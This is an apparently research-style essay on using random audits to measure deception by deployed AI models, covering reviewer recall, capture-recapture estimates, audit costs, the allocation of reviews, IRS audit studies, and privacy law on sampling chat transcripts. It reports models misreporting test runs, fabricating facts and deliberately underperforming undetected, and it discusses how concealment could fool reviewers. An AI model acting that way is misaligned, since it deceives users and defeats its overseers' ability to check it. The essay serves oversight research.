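Giving reviewers different evidence will probably help more than using models from different companies as reviewers. One reviewer could read the chain of thought, while another sees only the actions and checks them against outside records. The second reviewer would never see a false excuse in the chain of thought, so it could not be misled by one.

### Three checks on what reviewers miss

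An auditor can estimate some of what a deep review missed by reviewing a subsample again, inserting known cases of deception, or comparing two independent reviews. In an invented example, reviewers examine 10,000 randomly drawn transcripts, find 40 deceptive ones and clear the other 9,960.

#### Reviewing a subsample again

The auditor draws 200 of the 9,960 cleared transcripts at random and spends far more effort on each. The new reviewers should have evidence that the first ones lacked. They can run the agent's code, ask the customer what happened afterwards, or give the model the same task 50 more times to see whether it usually succeeds. Repeating the task is one of the few ways to investigate deliberate underperformance, but a single unexplained failure would still prove little.

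If the second review finds one deceptive transcript among the 200, the auditor estimates about 50 missed cases, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 270. If it finds none, there could still be nearly 150 missed cases, and the first review's recall could be as low as 21%. A second review of 200 transcripts is therefore too small to be reassuring.

A re-review that takes more effort can find deception the first reviewers missed, just as auditors of American business owners found much more unreported income when they examined the businesses themselves. But the re-review can miss deception too, and neither review will catch deception that leaves no trace in any available record.

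#### Inserting known cases

The auditor can mix transcripts known to be deceptive into the review queue, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and count how many the reviewers catch. The auditor leaves these inserted cases out of the prevalence estimate. If reviewers catch 70 of 100, their recall for cases of that kind is about 70%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 79%.

Inserting known deceptions into the audited traffic is the most direct way to measure recall, but the result may not carry over to other kinds of deception. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, found that the monitors missed safety and permission violations least often but frequently missed sycophancy and bias. An auditor who inserted only false claims about test runs would learn little about recall for misleading omissions.

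The deceptive cases inserted into an audit to measure reviewers' recall should vary in type and difficulty, and people outside the review team should prepare them. One approach is to take real transcripts and change what the model did or reported. Another is to instruct a capable model to deceive and hide it, which produces harder cases. Reviewers may recognise either kind as artificial, which would make the measured recall too high. Neither approach can produce a kind of deception that nobody has thought of and no model has shown when asked.

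#### Comparing two independent reviews

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two reviews of the same transcripts. In the example, a second team reviews all 10,000 transcripts without seeing the first team's verdicts and finds 30 deceptive ones, 24 of which the first team also found.

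The second team found 24 of the first team's 40 cases, so its recall appears to be 60%. If its 30 cases are 60% of the total, the total is 50:

estimated total = (first team's cases × second team's cases) / cases both found = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

The two teams found 46 different cases between them (40 + 30 − 24), so the estimate implies that both missed four.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies more advanced versions of the method to deaths in Gaza, lists the assumptions behind this formula. The population must not change between the two counts, every member must have the same nonzero chance of capture, the captures must be independent, and the records must be matched correctly. A fixed set of transcripts satisfies the first assumption and makes matching easy. Equal chances and independence are much less likely, because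 a deception that is hard for one team to recognise is usually hard for the other.

The table shows how this affects the estimate. In every row, 50 of the deceptions are ordinary ones, which the first team recognises 80% of the time and the second 60%:

| Deceptions in the sample | True total | First team | Second team | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary | 50 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 |
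| 50 ordinary and 50 that neither team can recognise | 100 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 |
| 50 ordinary and 100 subtle that each team recognises 10% of the time | 150 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 80 |

The auditor sees identical data in the first two rows, although the second has twice as many deceptions. In the third row, the teams work independently on each kind of case, but the estimate is little more than half the true total because both teams mostly find the easy cases.

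The usual margin of error does not account for deceptions that neither team could see. For the original counts, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 45 to 55, and it would give the same interval if the sample held 50 more deceptions that both teams were unable to detect.

Researchers in other fields know this weakness well. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that in public health and demography, a person on one list is often more likely to be on the other, which makes estimates too low. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the method on a problem closer to an audit, finding relevant items among 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search found 49 and a search by meaning found 56, with 30 in common, which implies about 91 in total. Because the two searches probably missed some of the same markets, the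 paper treats that figure as a diagnostic rather than a total.

An auditor can use capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of deceptive cases in a sample from the overlap between two review teams' findings. If the estimate is well above the number of cases found, the teams are missing many. If it is close to that number, the teams may have found nearly everything or may both be missing the same kinds of cases. Giving the teams different evidence makes shared misses less likely, but it can push the estimate too high if each team finds cases that the other had no means of seeing. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since usually only one team raises them, so the auditor should confirm cases before counting them.

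### Testing the claim that early deception is clumsy

The claim that early deception is clumsy predicts that today's models seldom deceive skilfully, and that crude attempts will come before good ones. A catalogue of flagged cases cannot test this, but a random audit with the checks above can test part of it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of an earlier era, which suffered from researcher bias and never made clear what would count as evidence. Auditors could avoid that mistake by writing down in advance how they will read each result:

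| Audit result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most inserted subtle cases, and a large re-review of cleared transcripts finds almost nothing | Supports it |
| More effort uncovers some further cases, many of them botched attempts at concealment | Supports it |
| A re-review finds well-hidden cases about as often as the first review found clumsy ones | Counts against it |
| Skilful concealment appears in a new model, although careful audits found no crude attempts in earlier ones | Counts against it |
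| Nearly all flagged cases are clumsy | Fits both views |
| The sample is clean, but nobody has measured recall for subtle cases | Fits both views |
| Two similar AI reviewers agree on almost every case | Fits both views |

A re-review that finds no deception is stronger evidence that none was hidden if it covers more transcripts. If the 9,960 cleared transcripts contained 40 well-hidden deceptions, one for every case found, a re-review of 200 would have a 44% chance of finding none, so a clean result would be weak evidence. With 2,000 transcripts the chance falls to about 0.01%, or about 1% if the re-review detects only half of the hidden cases in its sample.

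Optimists have reasons to expect audit results that support their view. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the idea that an AI might cooperate until it is strong enough not to, reports that Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies quickly become complicated. *preparing for a warning shot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a model may act too early if it expects retraining to change its values, or may misjudge its own abilities because they are uneven.

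A strong argument for random audits is that a deceptive model has to escape notice every time. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts is deceptive and reviewers recognise only 1% of those, a sample of 300,000 would still yield three recognised cases on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. One well-documented case would be enough to start an investigation, though not to estimate the rate of deception accurately.

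Sceptics can answer that this calculation treats each deception as a separate chance of failure. If a method of concealment works on the reviewers once, it may work in all 300 deceptive transcripts. They can add that most of the clumsy cases on record are probably everyday deception, which is weak evidence of how skilful a strategic deceiver would be. And a model that was good both at deceiving and at judging its chances might not try until it expected to succeed, so there would be no early attempts to find.

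Tom Davidson, replying to a sceptic on the Alignment Forum, accepts that weak schemers might behave well, but argues that people could then use those models to do a lot of intellectual work on tests that would catch the next generation. The plan depends on the models doing that work honestly, and it is especially hard to tell whether poor safety research is deliberate. There is some evidence for the plan, since AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in its tests, though it cautions that models may act differently outside simulations. A company relying on this plan could sample its models' safety work at a much higher rate than other traffic, and have people repeat some of the experiments.

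## What deep review costs and how to divide it

An auditor who finds no deception in 300,000 random transcripts can conclude that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000, provided the reviewers miss nothing. At 30 minutes per transcript, human review would take 150,000 hours. A language model could read them all for about $24,000, but people would have to check its verdicts. The auditor therefore has to decide which transcripts people should read, and how many of those should be ones the model did not flag.

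### Pricing an audit of 300,000 transcripts

At an assumed $60 an hour, 150,000 hours of human review would cost $9 million and occupy about 83 people for a year. Even 30 minutes per transcript may be too little. A transcript of 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 words, would take an hour to read at 250 words a minute, so reviewers would have to skim the tool output.

At that length, the sample is 6 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing* both list a capable model at $4 per million input tokens, which gives the $24,000. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict per transcript, at $20 per million, the output adds $12,000. Both companies halve the price for batch work, which suits an audit because nobody needs an immediate answer.

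| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One pass, standard | One pass, batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $900 | $450 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $1,920 | $960 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $72,000 | $36,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $90,000 | $45,000 |

These autumn 2026 prices will soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80% in July, so the same pass cost about five times as much before then. OpenAI calls Sol's price promotional and promises it only until 21 November, but it lists the newer GPT-6 Sol at half that price.

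Deep review takes more than one reading. A reviewer model that checks claims one after another has to process the transcript again at each step, so ten steps would raise the input cost from $24,000 to $240,000. Prompt caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed, would reduce that to about $41,000 at Anthropic's rates for Opus 5.5. Five web searches per transcript, at $10 per 1,000 searches, would add $15,000, and one short session per transcript in OpenAI's smallest code container would add $9,000.

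Storing the sample costs little. At about four bytes per token, it takes up 24 gigabytes, which would cost about $900 a year in OpenAI's searchable storage at $0.10 per gigabyte a day. Keeping copies of the files and software an agent worked on, so that reviewers can rerun its code, could take far more space.

An audit might combine these as follows. The hours and hourly rates are assumptions:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
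|---|---|---|
| Two quick model readings | Opus 5.5, batch | $36,000 |
| One ten-step model review | Opus 5.5, with caching | $53,000 |
| Tools | Five searches and one container session each | $24,000 |
| Human review | 5,000 transcripts, 30 minutes each at $60 an hour | $150,000 |
| Specialists | 200 transcripts, four hours each at $150 an hour | $120,000 |
| Storage | One year | $900 |
| Total | | about $384,000 |

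People would read fewer than 2% of the transcripts but account for 70% of the cost. They would review 5,000 transcripts, of which 3,000 were flagged by the models and 2,000 were drawn at random from those the models cleared. If the models flagged 5% of the sample instead of 1%, the extra human reviews would cost $360,000, about four times the price difference between a pass with the cheapest model in the first table and one with the most expensive. An auditor can therefore save money by using a more expensive model if it raises fewer false alarms.

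#### Long agent runs

Agent runs can be much longer than 20,000 tokens. If each of the 300,000 transcripts had 500,000 tokens, the input for one reading would cost $600,000 with Opus 5.5. It would cost $1.2 million with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI doubles the input price for long contexts. Haiku 5.5 would cost $75,000, even though it costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. A person would take about 25 hours to read one such run.

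Splitting each run into short pieces lowers the cost of review, but a reviewer who sees only one piece can miss a false claim that an earlier tool result contradicts. Reviewing fewer runs in full is probably better. The rule of three then gives a weaker limit on the deception rate, but the auditor can report that limit, while the number of contradictions reviewers missed because of splitting would be unknown.

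#### What companies pay

An AI company that runs its own models uses computing capacity it could otherwise sell, though it does not pay list prices. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool-using work for customers has a "significant compute cost", but gives no amount. Much of that cost comes from the volume of traffic. If a monitor had to read 2,000 tokens for each of ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion daily messages, it would read 5 trillion tokens a day. At batch list prices, the input alone would cost $250,000 a day with Haiku 5.5 and $10 million a day with Opus 5.5.

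### Why sample if a model can read everything?

Reading every transcript is cheap for a smaller service. Haiku 5.5 could read ten million transcripts of 20,000 tokens each for about $15,000 at batch prices. A company might reasonably ask why it should pay much more for the sample audit above, which examines only 3% of its traffic.

Reading every transcript is better than sampling for catching rare events. If one of the ten million transcripts contains a catastrophe, a monitor that reads them all and recognises half of such cases has a 50% chance of finding it. A random sample of 300,000 has only a 3% chance of including that transcript, however good the reviewers are.

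But having the monitor read every transcript does not show how much it misses, and running it again will mostly repeat its errors. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, for example, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. To find out what the monitor misses, somebody has to use a better method to examine a random sample of the transcripts it cleared.

The company could instead run the ten-step review above on every transcript. At about 26 cents per transcript, including tools, reviewing ten million would cost $2.6 million. If prices fall by another 80%, this may become routine monitoring. The company would then need an even more thorough check to measure the new monitor's recall. If that check involved people at $30 a transcript, applying it to all ten million would cost $300 million. The company would therefore still need to sample unless it could afford to use the most reliable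 review available on every transcript.

### Dividing reviews to measure the rate

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of a million transcripts. As in the earlier two-phase audit, 30% of the flagged transcripts are deceptive and 0.1% of the unflagged ones are. To measure the overall rate, an auditor with 6,000 reviews would do better to use most of them on unflagged transcripts, even though the flagged ones contain 3,000 of the 3,990 deceptions.

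The sampling variance of a stratified estimate is approximately

variance = sum over strata of W² × S² / n

where W is the stratum's share of traffic, n is the number of reviews it receives, and S is the standard deviation of its verdicts, which is √[p(1 − p)] when a share p is deceptive. One more review in a stratum reduces the variance by about W²S²/n². If each review there costs c, the reduction per dollar is W²S²/(c × n²). When this figure is higher in one stratum than in another, the auditor can improve the estimate by moving money to it. The best division makes the figures equal, which gives

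n proportional to W × S / √c

Statisticians call the version with equal costs Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. In the example, W × S is 0.01 × 0.458 = 0.0046 for flagged transcripts and 0.99 × 0.0316 = 0.0313 for unflagged ones. The unflagged share of reviews should be

0.0313 / (0.0313 + 0.0046) = 87%

or about 5,230 of the 6,000. Deception is rare among unflagged transcripts, but any error in estimating its rate applies to 99% of the traffic.

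The number of reviews a stratum gets should fall with the square root of its cost per review, so a stratum that is four times as expensive to review should get half as many reviews as it otherwise would. If flagged transcripts cost four times as much to review as unflagged ones, perhaps because many are long agent runs, about 93% of reviews should go to unflagged transcripts, using 77% of the money.

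The formula uses the deception rates that the audit is supposed to measure, so the auditor has to start with guesses. Small errors do little harm. The earlier audit put 83% of its reviews into unflagged transcripts instead of the optimal 87%, which widened the margin of error by less than 1%. An auditor who guessed that only 0.01% of unflagged transcripts were deceptive would give them 68% of reviews, and the margin would be about 8% wider than with the optimal split. With a guess of 0.001%, the share falls to 41% and the margin is 38% wider. An auditor who trusted the monitor completely would assign no reviews to unflagged transcripts and could never discover deception that the monitor missed. It is safer to base the guess for unflagged transcripts on the upper limit from a previous audit than on the monitor's reputation.

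The best division also depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. To measure the monitor's recall as precisely as possible, the auditor should send about 95% of reviews to unflagged transcripts, because the number of cases the monitor missed is much less certain than the number it caught.

### Catching cases or measuring them

A company also reviews transcripts to catch deceptions, so that it can warn users and fix the model. For that purpose flagged transcripts come first, since a review of one is 300 times as likely to find a deception. The table shows how 6,000 reviews would perform under different divisions, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and draw at random within each group:

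| Unflagged reviews | Flagged reviews | Expected cases found | Standard error of the estimated total (true total 3,990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,940 | 60 | 24 | 715 |
| 5,234 | 766 | 235 | 460 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 903 | 575 |
| 1,200 | 4,800 | 1,441 | 905 |
| 0 | 6,000 | 1,800 | Cannot be calculated |

The division in the second row is the most precise, but the one in the last row finds nearly eight times as many cases. An even split seems like a good compromise, because it finds almost four times as many cases as the most precise division, with a margin of error only 25% wider.

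Organisations usually compromise by reserving a fixed share of reviews for random selection and targeting the rest. At the IRS, the random share was once only about 2%, judging by Erard's audit counts.

Reserving a fixed share of reviews for the random audit keeps managers from using them to catch more cases, but it can leave too few reviews to measure deception. Reserving 20% of the 6,000 reviews gives 1,200 for unflagged transcripts, which would contain 1.2 deceptions on average and none 30% of the time. The company should therefore first work out how many random reviews it needs, then reserve that number even if its total budget later shrinks.

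### The IRS research on choosing audits

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to study this conflict in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). They treated it as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns the payoff only of those it picks. Here each option is a tax return, and the payoff is the extra tax that an audit finds. The usual aim is to maximise the payoff, but this program also had to estimate the average payoff over all returns, including those it did not select for audit.

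The data came from the IRS's random audits for 2006 to 2014, which numbered about 12,800 to 15,600 a year. Because the IRS had audited all these returns, the researchers knew what each choice would have found. In each of 20 repetitions, they offered the program 80% of each year's returns and let it pick 600. The program predicted each return's payoff from 500 items of information and received the results a year late, so its choices for the first two years were random.

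They compared several strategies:

- The greedy strategy always picks the returns with the highest predicted payoff and uses the predictions to estimate the average.
- A second strategy picks 10% of returns at random and the rest greedily.
- Adaptive Bin Sampling, their own method, groups returns by predicted payoff and draws more often from the higher groups, while giving every return some chance. It then weights the results with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In the two versions below, it first picks 480 returns greedily and draws the other 120 by chance.

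| Strategy | Extra tax found over nine years | Average bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% random, estimate from predictions | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
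| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The last four have no bias in theory, and their small bias figures come from the limited number of repetitions. The precision-favouring version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much tax as random audits, with 1.7 times the standard deviation. (The paper calls this a ratio of variances, but its figures are standard deviations.) This version would need roughly 2.8 times as many audits to match the precision of random audits.

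Raising the random share to 40% of audits reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from the random part to 20.6%, but it also reduced the tax found to $33.1 million. Adaptive Bin Sampling found over $7 million more and was only slightly less precise. Its 480 greedy choices also contribute to the estimate without adding sampling error, because each was certain to be picked and represents only itself. An AI company could do the same by reviewing every transcript above a certain risk score and sampling the rest with known probabilities.

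The results also provide an argument against unbiased methods. When Henderson and colleagues combined bias and random error into one measure, the typical error was 10.5% for the strategy with 10% random audits and a prediction-based estimate, 13.1% for the all-random strategy, and 26.8% for the better version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. The prediction-based estimate benefits from reusing data from earlier years. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public purposes. The case for caution is stronger with AI, because a new model may deceive in ways that earlier data do not predict, and the estimate would not reveal the resulting bias.

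But targeted audits were useful for training. The program found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less tax when it learned only from randomly chosen returns. An AI company should probably train its monitor on both flagged and random transcripts, and correct for how it chose them.

Henderson and colleagues suggest that online platforms face the same problem when moderators must both remove the worst posts and estimate how common forbidden posts are. Serious deception by AI models is much rarer than errors in the audited tax returns, about half of which needed a correction. If 0.1% of transcripts contained serious deception, a random sample of 120 would include none of them 89% of the time. Henderson and colleagues also assumed that every audit costs the same, treated the auditors' findings as correct and ignored deterrence. They say that the IRS is using this and related research to improve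 its selection methods, but that no model from the paper will select audits directly.

### When a random audit is not worth its price

An audit is useful only if its result could change what the company does. Suppose a company is about to spend $2 million on a safeguard that it would not need if missed deceptions were very rare. A $384,000 audit pays for itself on that decision alone if it has at least a 19% chance of showing that the safeguard is unnecessary. A company that would buy the safeguard whatever the audit found has no reason to pay for the audit, unless it needs the rate of missed deceptions for something else, such as reporting to a regulator.

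Random sampling is also the wrong choice for a small deployment. If a company's agent produced 2,000 runs a month, a ten-step model review of all of them would cost about $500 at the prices above, and people could then read several hundred runs.

If flagged cases already show a common fault, such as an agent that often claims to have run tests it skipped, the company can fix the fault without knowing exactly how often it happens. A random audit becomes useful after the fix, to check whether the fault has disappeared or only become harder to notice.

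A larger sample is poor value when reviewers rarely recognise the deception. If their recall is 2%, doubling a sample in which they find no deception only halves the upper limit on the deception rate, while raising recall to 20% would cut the limit to a tenth with no extra transcripts. An auditor who does not know the reviewers' recall should measure it by inserting known cases and re-reviewing cleared transcripts before paying for a large sample.

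## Privacy limits on what may be sampled and who may read it

When a monitor flags a conversation, the company has a reason to read it. Random sampling gives no such reason, and nearly all the users whose conversations it exposes did nothing to prompt a review. If 1 in 100,000 transcripts is deceptive, a sample of 300,000 will contain only about three deceptive ones. Even in those three, the user is not under suspicion, because the audit examines the model. A tax audit, by contrast, burdens the person who filed the return.

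Reading users' transcripts can seriously invade their privacy. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) reports that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users and lists files, credentials and payment information among the things they share with it. Users as a group benefit from an audit because they are the people a deceptive model misleads, but only the few whose transcripts the auditor samples lose privacy.

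### Which transcripts a company may sample

Consumer services usually let users decide whether the company may use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues drew their ChatGPT sample only from users who allowed this. The rule is simple to apply, but a user who agrees to help improve a model may not expect a person to read a particular conversation.

Company policies can also make flagged conversations easier to review than randomly sampled ones. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer policy did not by default let staff read a conversation unless the user had agreed, for example by sending feedback, or the company needed to enforce its rules of use. The enforcement exception can cover a conversation flagged for rule-breaking but not one selected only by random draw.

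Retention periods create a similar bias. In 2025 Anthropic kept consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them and for about 30 days otherwise, but it could keep chats for up to two years if they were flagged for breaking its rules. Suppose a company flags 1% of its traffic, keeps flagged transcripts for two years and deletes the rest after 30 days. Flagged transcripts will then make up about 20% of what is in storage, and about 20% of a random sample drawn from it, despite being only 1% of traffic. An auditor can avoid this by drawing the sample every day, before anything expires.

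Transcripts that a company stores only to obey a court order may be off limits for any other use, including an audit. For part of 2025, a court order in the New York Times copyright case required OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that obligation ended on 26 September 2025, though the Times still wanted the company to keep a specific set of data from April to September.

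Business contracts are often stricter. OpenAI has offered some API customers "zero data retention", under which it does not store their content after processing a request, so an auditor would have nothing to sample later. A company could still run an automated check while it handles the request and keep only a count, if the contract allows it.

European law adds conditions that apply regardless of privacy settings. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data only for the purposes it specified when it collected the data, or for compatible ones. Statistical work counts as compatible if the company applies suitable safeguards. An audit that produces only a rate of deception is closer to statistical work than one that also reports users for breaking the rules.

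The company also needs a legal basis for reading the data. If it relies on its own legitimate interests rather than on consent, the reading must be necessary for those interests, and the users' interests must not outweigh them. The auditor can argue that reading only flagged conversations would leave out the cases the monitor missed, and that a smaller sample would be too imprecise. A written calculation of the sample size is therefore useful legal evidence. The same necessity requirement makes it hard to justify showing reviewers names if they could reach the same verdict without them. Any large random sample will also contain conversations about health, religion or sexuality, which need a further legal exception.

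An AI company usually acts as a processor under the GDPR when it serves business customers, handling data on their instructions. It therefore cannot audit their traffic for its own purposes without their agreement. If it wants to include business traffic in its sampling frame, it should negotiate for that when it signs the contract.

### How excluded traffic distorts the rate

Together, these rules and technical limits can exclude much of a company's traffic from sampling. After the exclusions described earlier, Williams and colleagues' sampling frame was mostly ordinary consumer chat.

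The overall rate of deception depends on both parts of the traffic. If a share s is in the frame, then

overall rate = s × rate inside the frame + (1 − s) × rate outside it

Suppose 40% of a company's transcripts are in the frame and a perfect audit finds that 0.30% of those are deceptive:

| Rate in the excluded 60% | Overall rate | Error if the company reports 0.30% for everything |
|---|---|---|
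| 0.10% | 0.18% | Too high by two-thirds |
| 0.30% | 0.30% | None |
| 1.00% | 0.72% | Too low by more than half |

Either error is plausible. A business that sends the same well-tested request a million times may see less deception than consumers do. A coding agent that works for hours has many more chances to misreport what it did. The direction of the error is hard to guess for people who refuse permission or use Temporary Chats.

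A larger sample does not reduce the error caused by excluding transcripts. With 700,000 transcripts, the margin of error on the 0.30% rate would be about 0.013 percentage points, but the error in the table's last row would still be 0.42 points. Without any assumption about the excluded transcripts, the auditor can conclude only that the overall rate is between 0.12% and 60.12%.

Reweighting can correct part of the error without anyone reading an excluded conversation. Suppose 10% of the transcripts in the frame involve tools, and the deception rate is 1.2% with tools and 0.2% without. That gives the 0.30% above. If usage records show that tools appear in 50% of all traffic, the auditor can weight the two rates equally and get 0.70%. This assumes that tool-using transcripts outside the frame are as deceptive as those inside it, which may be false if business agents run for 200 turns and consumer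 chats for five. Reweighting also cannot correct for a product that is missing from the frame, such as Codex when the frame contains only chats.

The company still needs some evidence from products missing from the audit. It could choose business customers at random and ask each to run the audit's grader on its own logs and send back only the counts. Some will refuse, perhaps those with the most sensitive work, so the auditor should report how many did. OpenAI studies agents using its employees' coding runs, which avoids the restrictions in customer contracts, but employees probably give agents different work than customers do and notice false reports more often.

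A change in privacy rules can also be mistaken for a change in the model. Williams and colleagues warn that privacy updates could alter the data available for replays. If a company makes its request for permission more prominent and the heaviest users decline, the measured rate of deception may fall although the model is the same. An auditor should record what share of traffic each rule excludes, and compare two periods only on the kinds of traffic that were eligible in both.

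### What each safeguard costs the reviewer

#### Removing identifiers

De-identification software replaces names, addresses, account numbers and similar details before anyone reads a transcript, but this can remove evidence a reviewer needs. For example, a user might write that her lease ends on 14 June, and the model might correctly repeat the date. If the software replaces the date in her message but misses it in the reply, the model appears to have made up the date.

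An error of this kind may explain the false findings that OpenAI suspects in its GPT-5.5 tests. Those false findings may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently, which would be the more serious problem. If redaction causes 50 false findings per 100,000 turns for one model and 100 for another, two equally honest models will appear to differ by 50 per 100,000. That is nearly as large as the measured rise in fabricated facts from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

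Consistent placeholders would prevent some of these errors. If the software replaces a name with the same label wherever it occurs, including in the tool records, reviewers can still check whether the model repeated it correctly. The auditor can measure the errors that remain by running the grader before and after redaction on transcripts whose owners have agreed to it.

Redaction also leaves some private material. OpenAI told the court in the New York Times case that its redaction process is not intended to remove private text that does not identify anyone. *OpenAI slams court order* reports that the company gave the example of a Washington Post reporter using ChatGPT to help prepare an article. Someone reading that conversation could still see the unpublished story after the reporter's name was removed.

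#### Letting only a model read

Anthropic described a different approach in 2024 with Clio, a system for studying how people use its Claude models. Claude summarises each conversation and groups similar summaries. It then describes each group without private details, and the system drops groups that cover too few people or conversations. Analysts see the descriptions and sizes of the remaining groups, but not the conversations.

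A similar system could count deceptive transcripts in traffic that people are not allowed to read. But if it protects users' privacy by dropping every group with fewer than 50 users, analysts will never see a new kind of deception that appears with 12 users in a million transcripts. An auditor could partly avoid this by reporting a single total for all kinds of suspected deception, but would not know what the individual cases were.

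The larger problem is that nobody can check the model's verdicts against the originals. The methods for correcting a model grader's errors rely on human labels for some of the same transcripts. An auditor can still measure recall by inserting invented deceptive transcripts, which expose no user. The auditor can also measure the false-alarm rate on conversations from consenting users. Both figures might be wrong for the traffic that people can't read.

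#### Adding noise to the results

A published rate can itself reveal something about a person. If a company reports two deceptive transcripts in a small customer's traffic one week and three after a single user joins, the customer can guess whose conversation was the third. Differential privacy limits what such comparisons can reveal. A procedure satisfies it at level ε if, for any possible set of results,

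probability with one person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A small ε means that the results look nearly the same whether or not that person was included.

For a count that one person can change by at most one, the usual method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. About 95% of the time, the noise is between −3/ε and +3/ε, so at ε = 1 the published count is usually within three of the real one. An error of three hardly matters for a count of 2,000, but it can turn three cases into none, or the reverse. The rule of three for clean samples therefore can't be applied directly to a published zero, because the real count may not be zero.

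More detailed counts are less accurate. If one conversation could count towards all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the company would have to divide ε among them, and each count could be off by about 60. Protecting a user with many sampled transcripts also requires more noise, unless the auditor limits how many each person can contribute.

Random sampling recovers some of the lost protection. If each person's data have only a probability q of entering the sample, and nobody learns who was in it, the effective level falls to

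ln[1 + q × (e^ε − 1)]

When an analysis with ε = 1 is run on a random 3% sample, the effective ε for the full traffic is about 0.05. However, differential privacy only limits what people can learn about individuals from the published results, not what reviewers learn by reading the transcripts.

#### Restricting who can read

A company can let a few trained reviewers read transcripts on a system that blocks copying and logs every file they open. This preserves the evidence best but makes deep review harder. Pasting a user's text into a search engine to check a claim discloses it to another company, and asking the customer what happened next reveals that somebody read the conversation. Small teams also take longer, and their members may share blind spots.

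Reviewers often don't need the whole conversation. To judge whether an agent ran the tests it reported, a reviewer needs the report, the relevant tool records and perhaps a few lines of reasoning. A model could select those parts and withhold the rest until the reviewer gives a reason to see it. The model might leave out evidence of deception, so reviewers should still read a small random share of transcripts in full.

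### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A court has already weighed the privacy of people in a random sample of AI conversations, in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers followed. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how the models used their work.

The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to order a sample of 120 million logs out of the tens of billions that OpenAI kept. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and did not include API traffic or the business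 and education versions of ChatGPT.

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. This would have replaced a random sample with conversations selected by the defendant. On 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed the plaintiffs' content. It said the plaintiffs had conceded this, which Judge Wang disputed. OpenAI's figure would leave fewer than 2,000 conversations relevant to that claim. OpenAI also argued that whole conversations reveal more than single prompts and answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that a court had ordered five million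 samples in a case against Anthropic.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He agreed that conversations without the plaintiffs' text could still matter, because they might support OpenAI's fair-use defence. He found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and a protective order restricting use of the data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* says that only the Times' lawyers and expert analysts may see the conversations, and that lawyers considered the risk of re-identification almost non-existent under those conditions.

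Judge Stein found that the earlier wiretap case OpenAI had relied on differed from this one, because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and nobody questioned its right to keep them. He also held that no legal authority required the court to choose the least burdensome method of disclosure. An AI company auditing its own traffic in Europe would face a stricter test, since the GDPR requires that reading the conversations be necessary.

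The removal of identifiers then became a separate dispute. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* that on 15 January Judge Wang found OpenAI had redacted far too much and told it to redo the work quickly and redact less. The same software can thus leave a journalist's unpublished story readable while removing too much for an analyst to work with.

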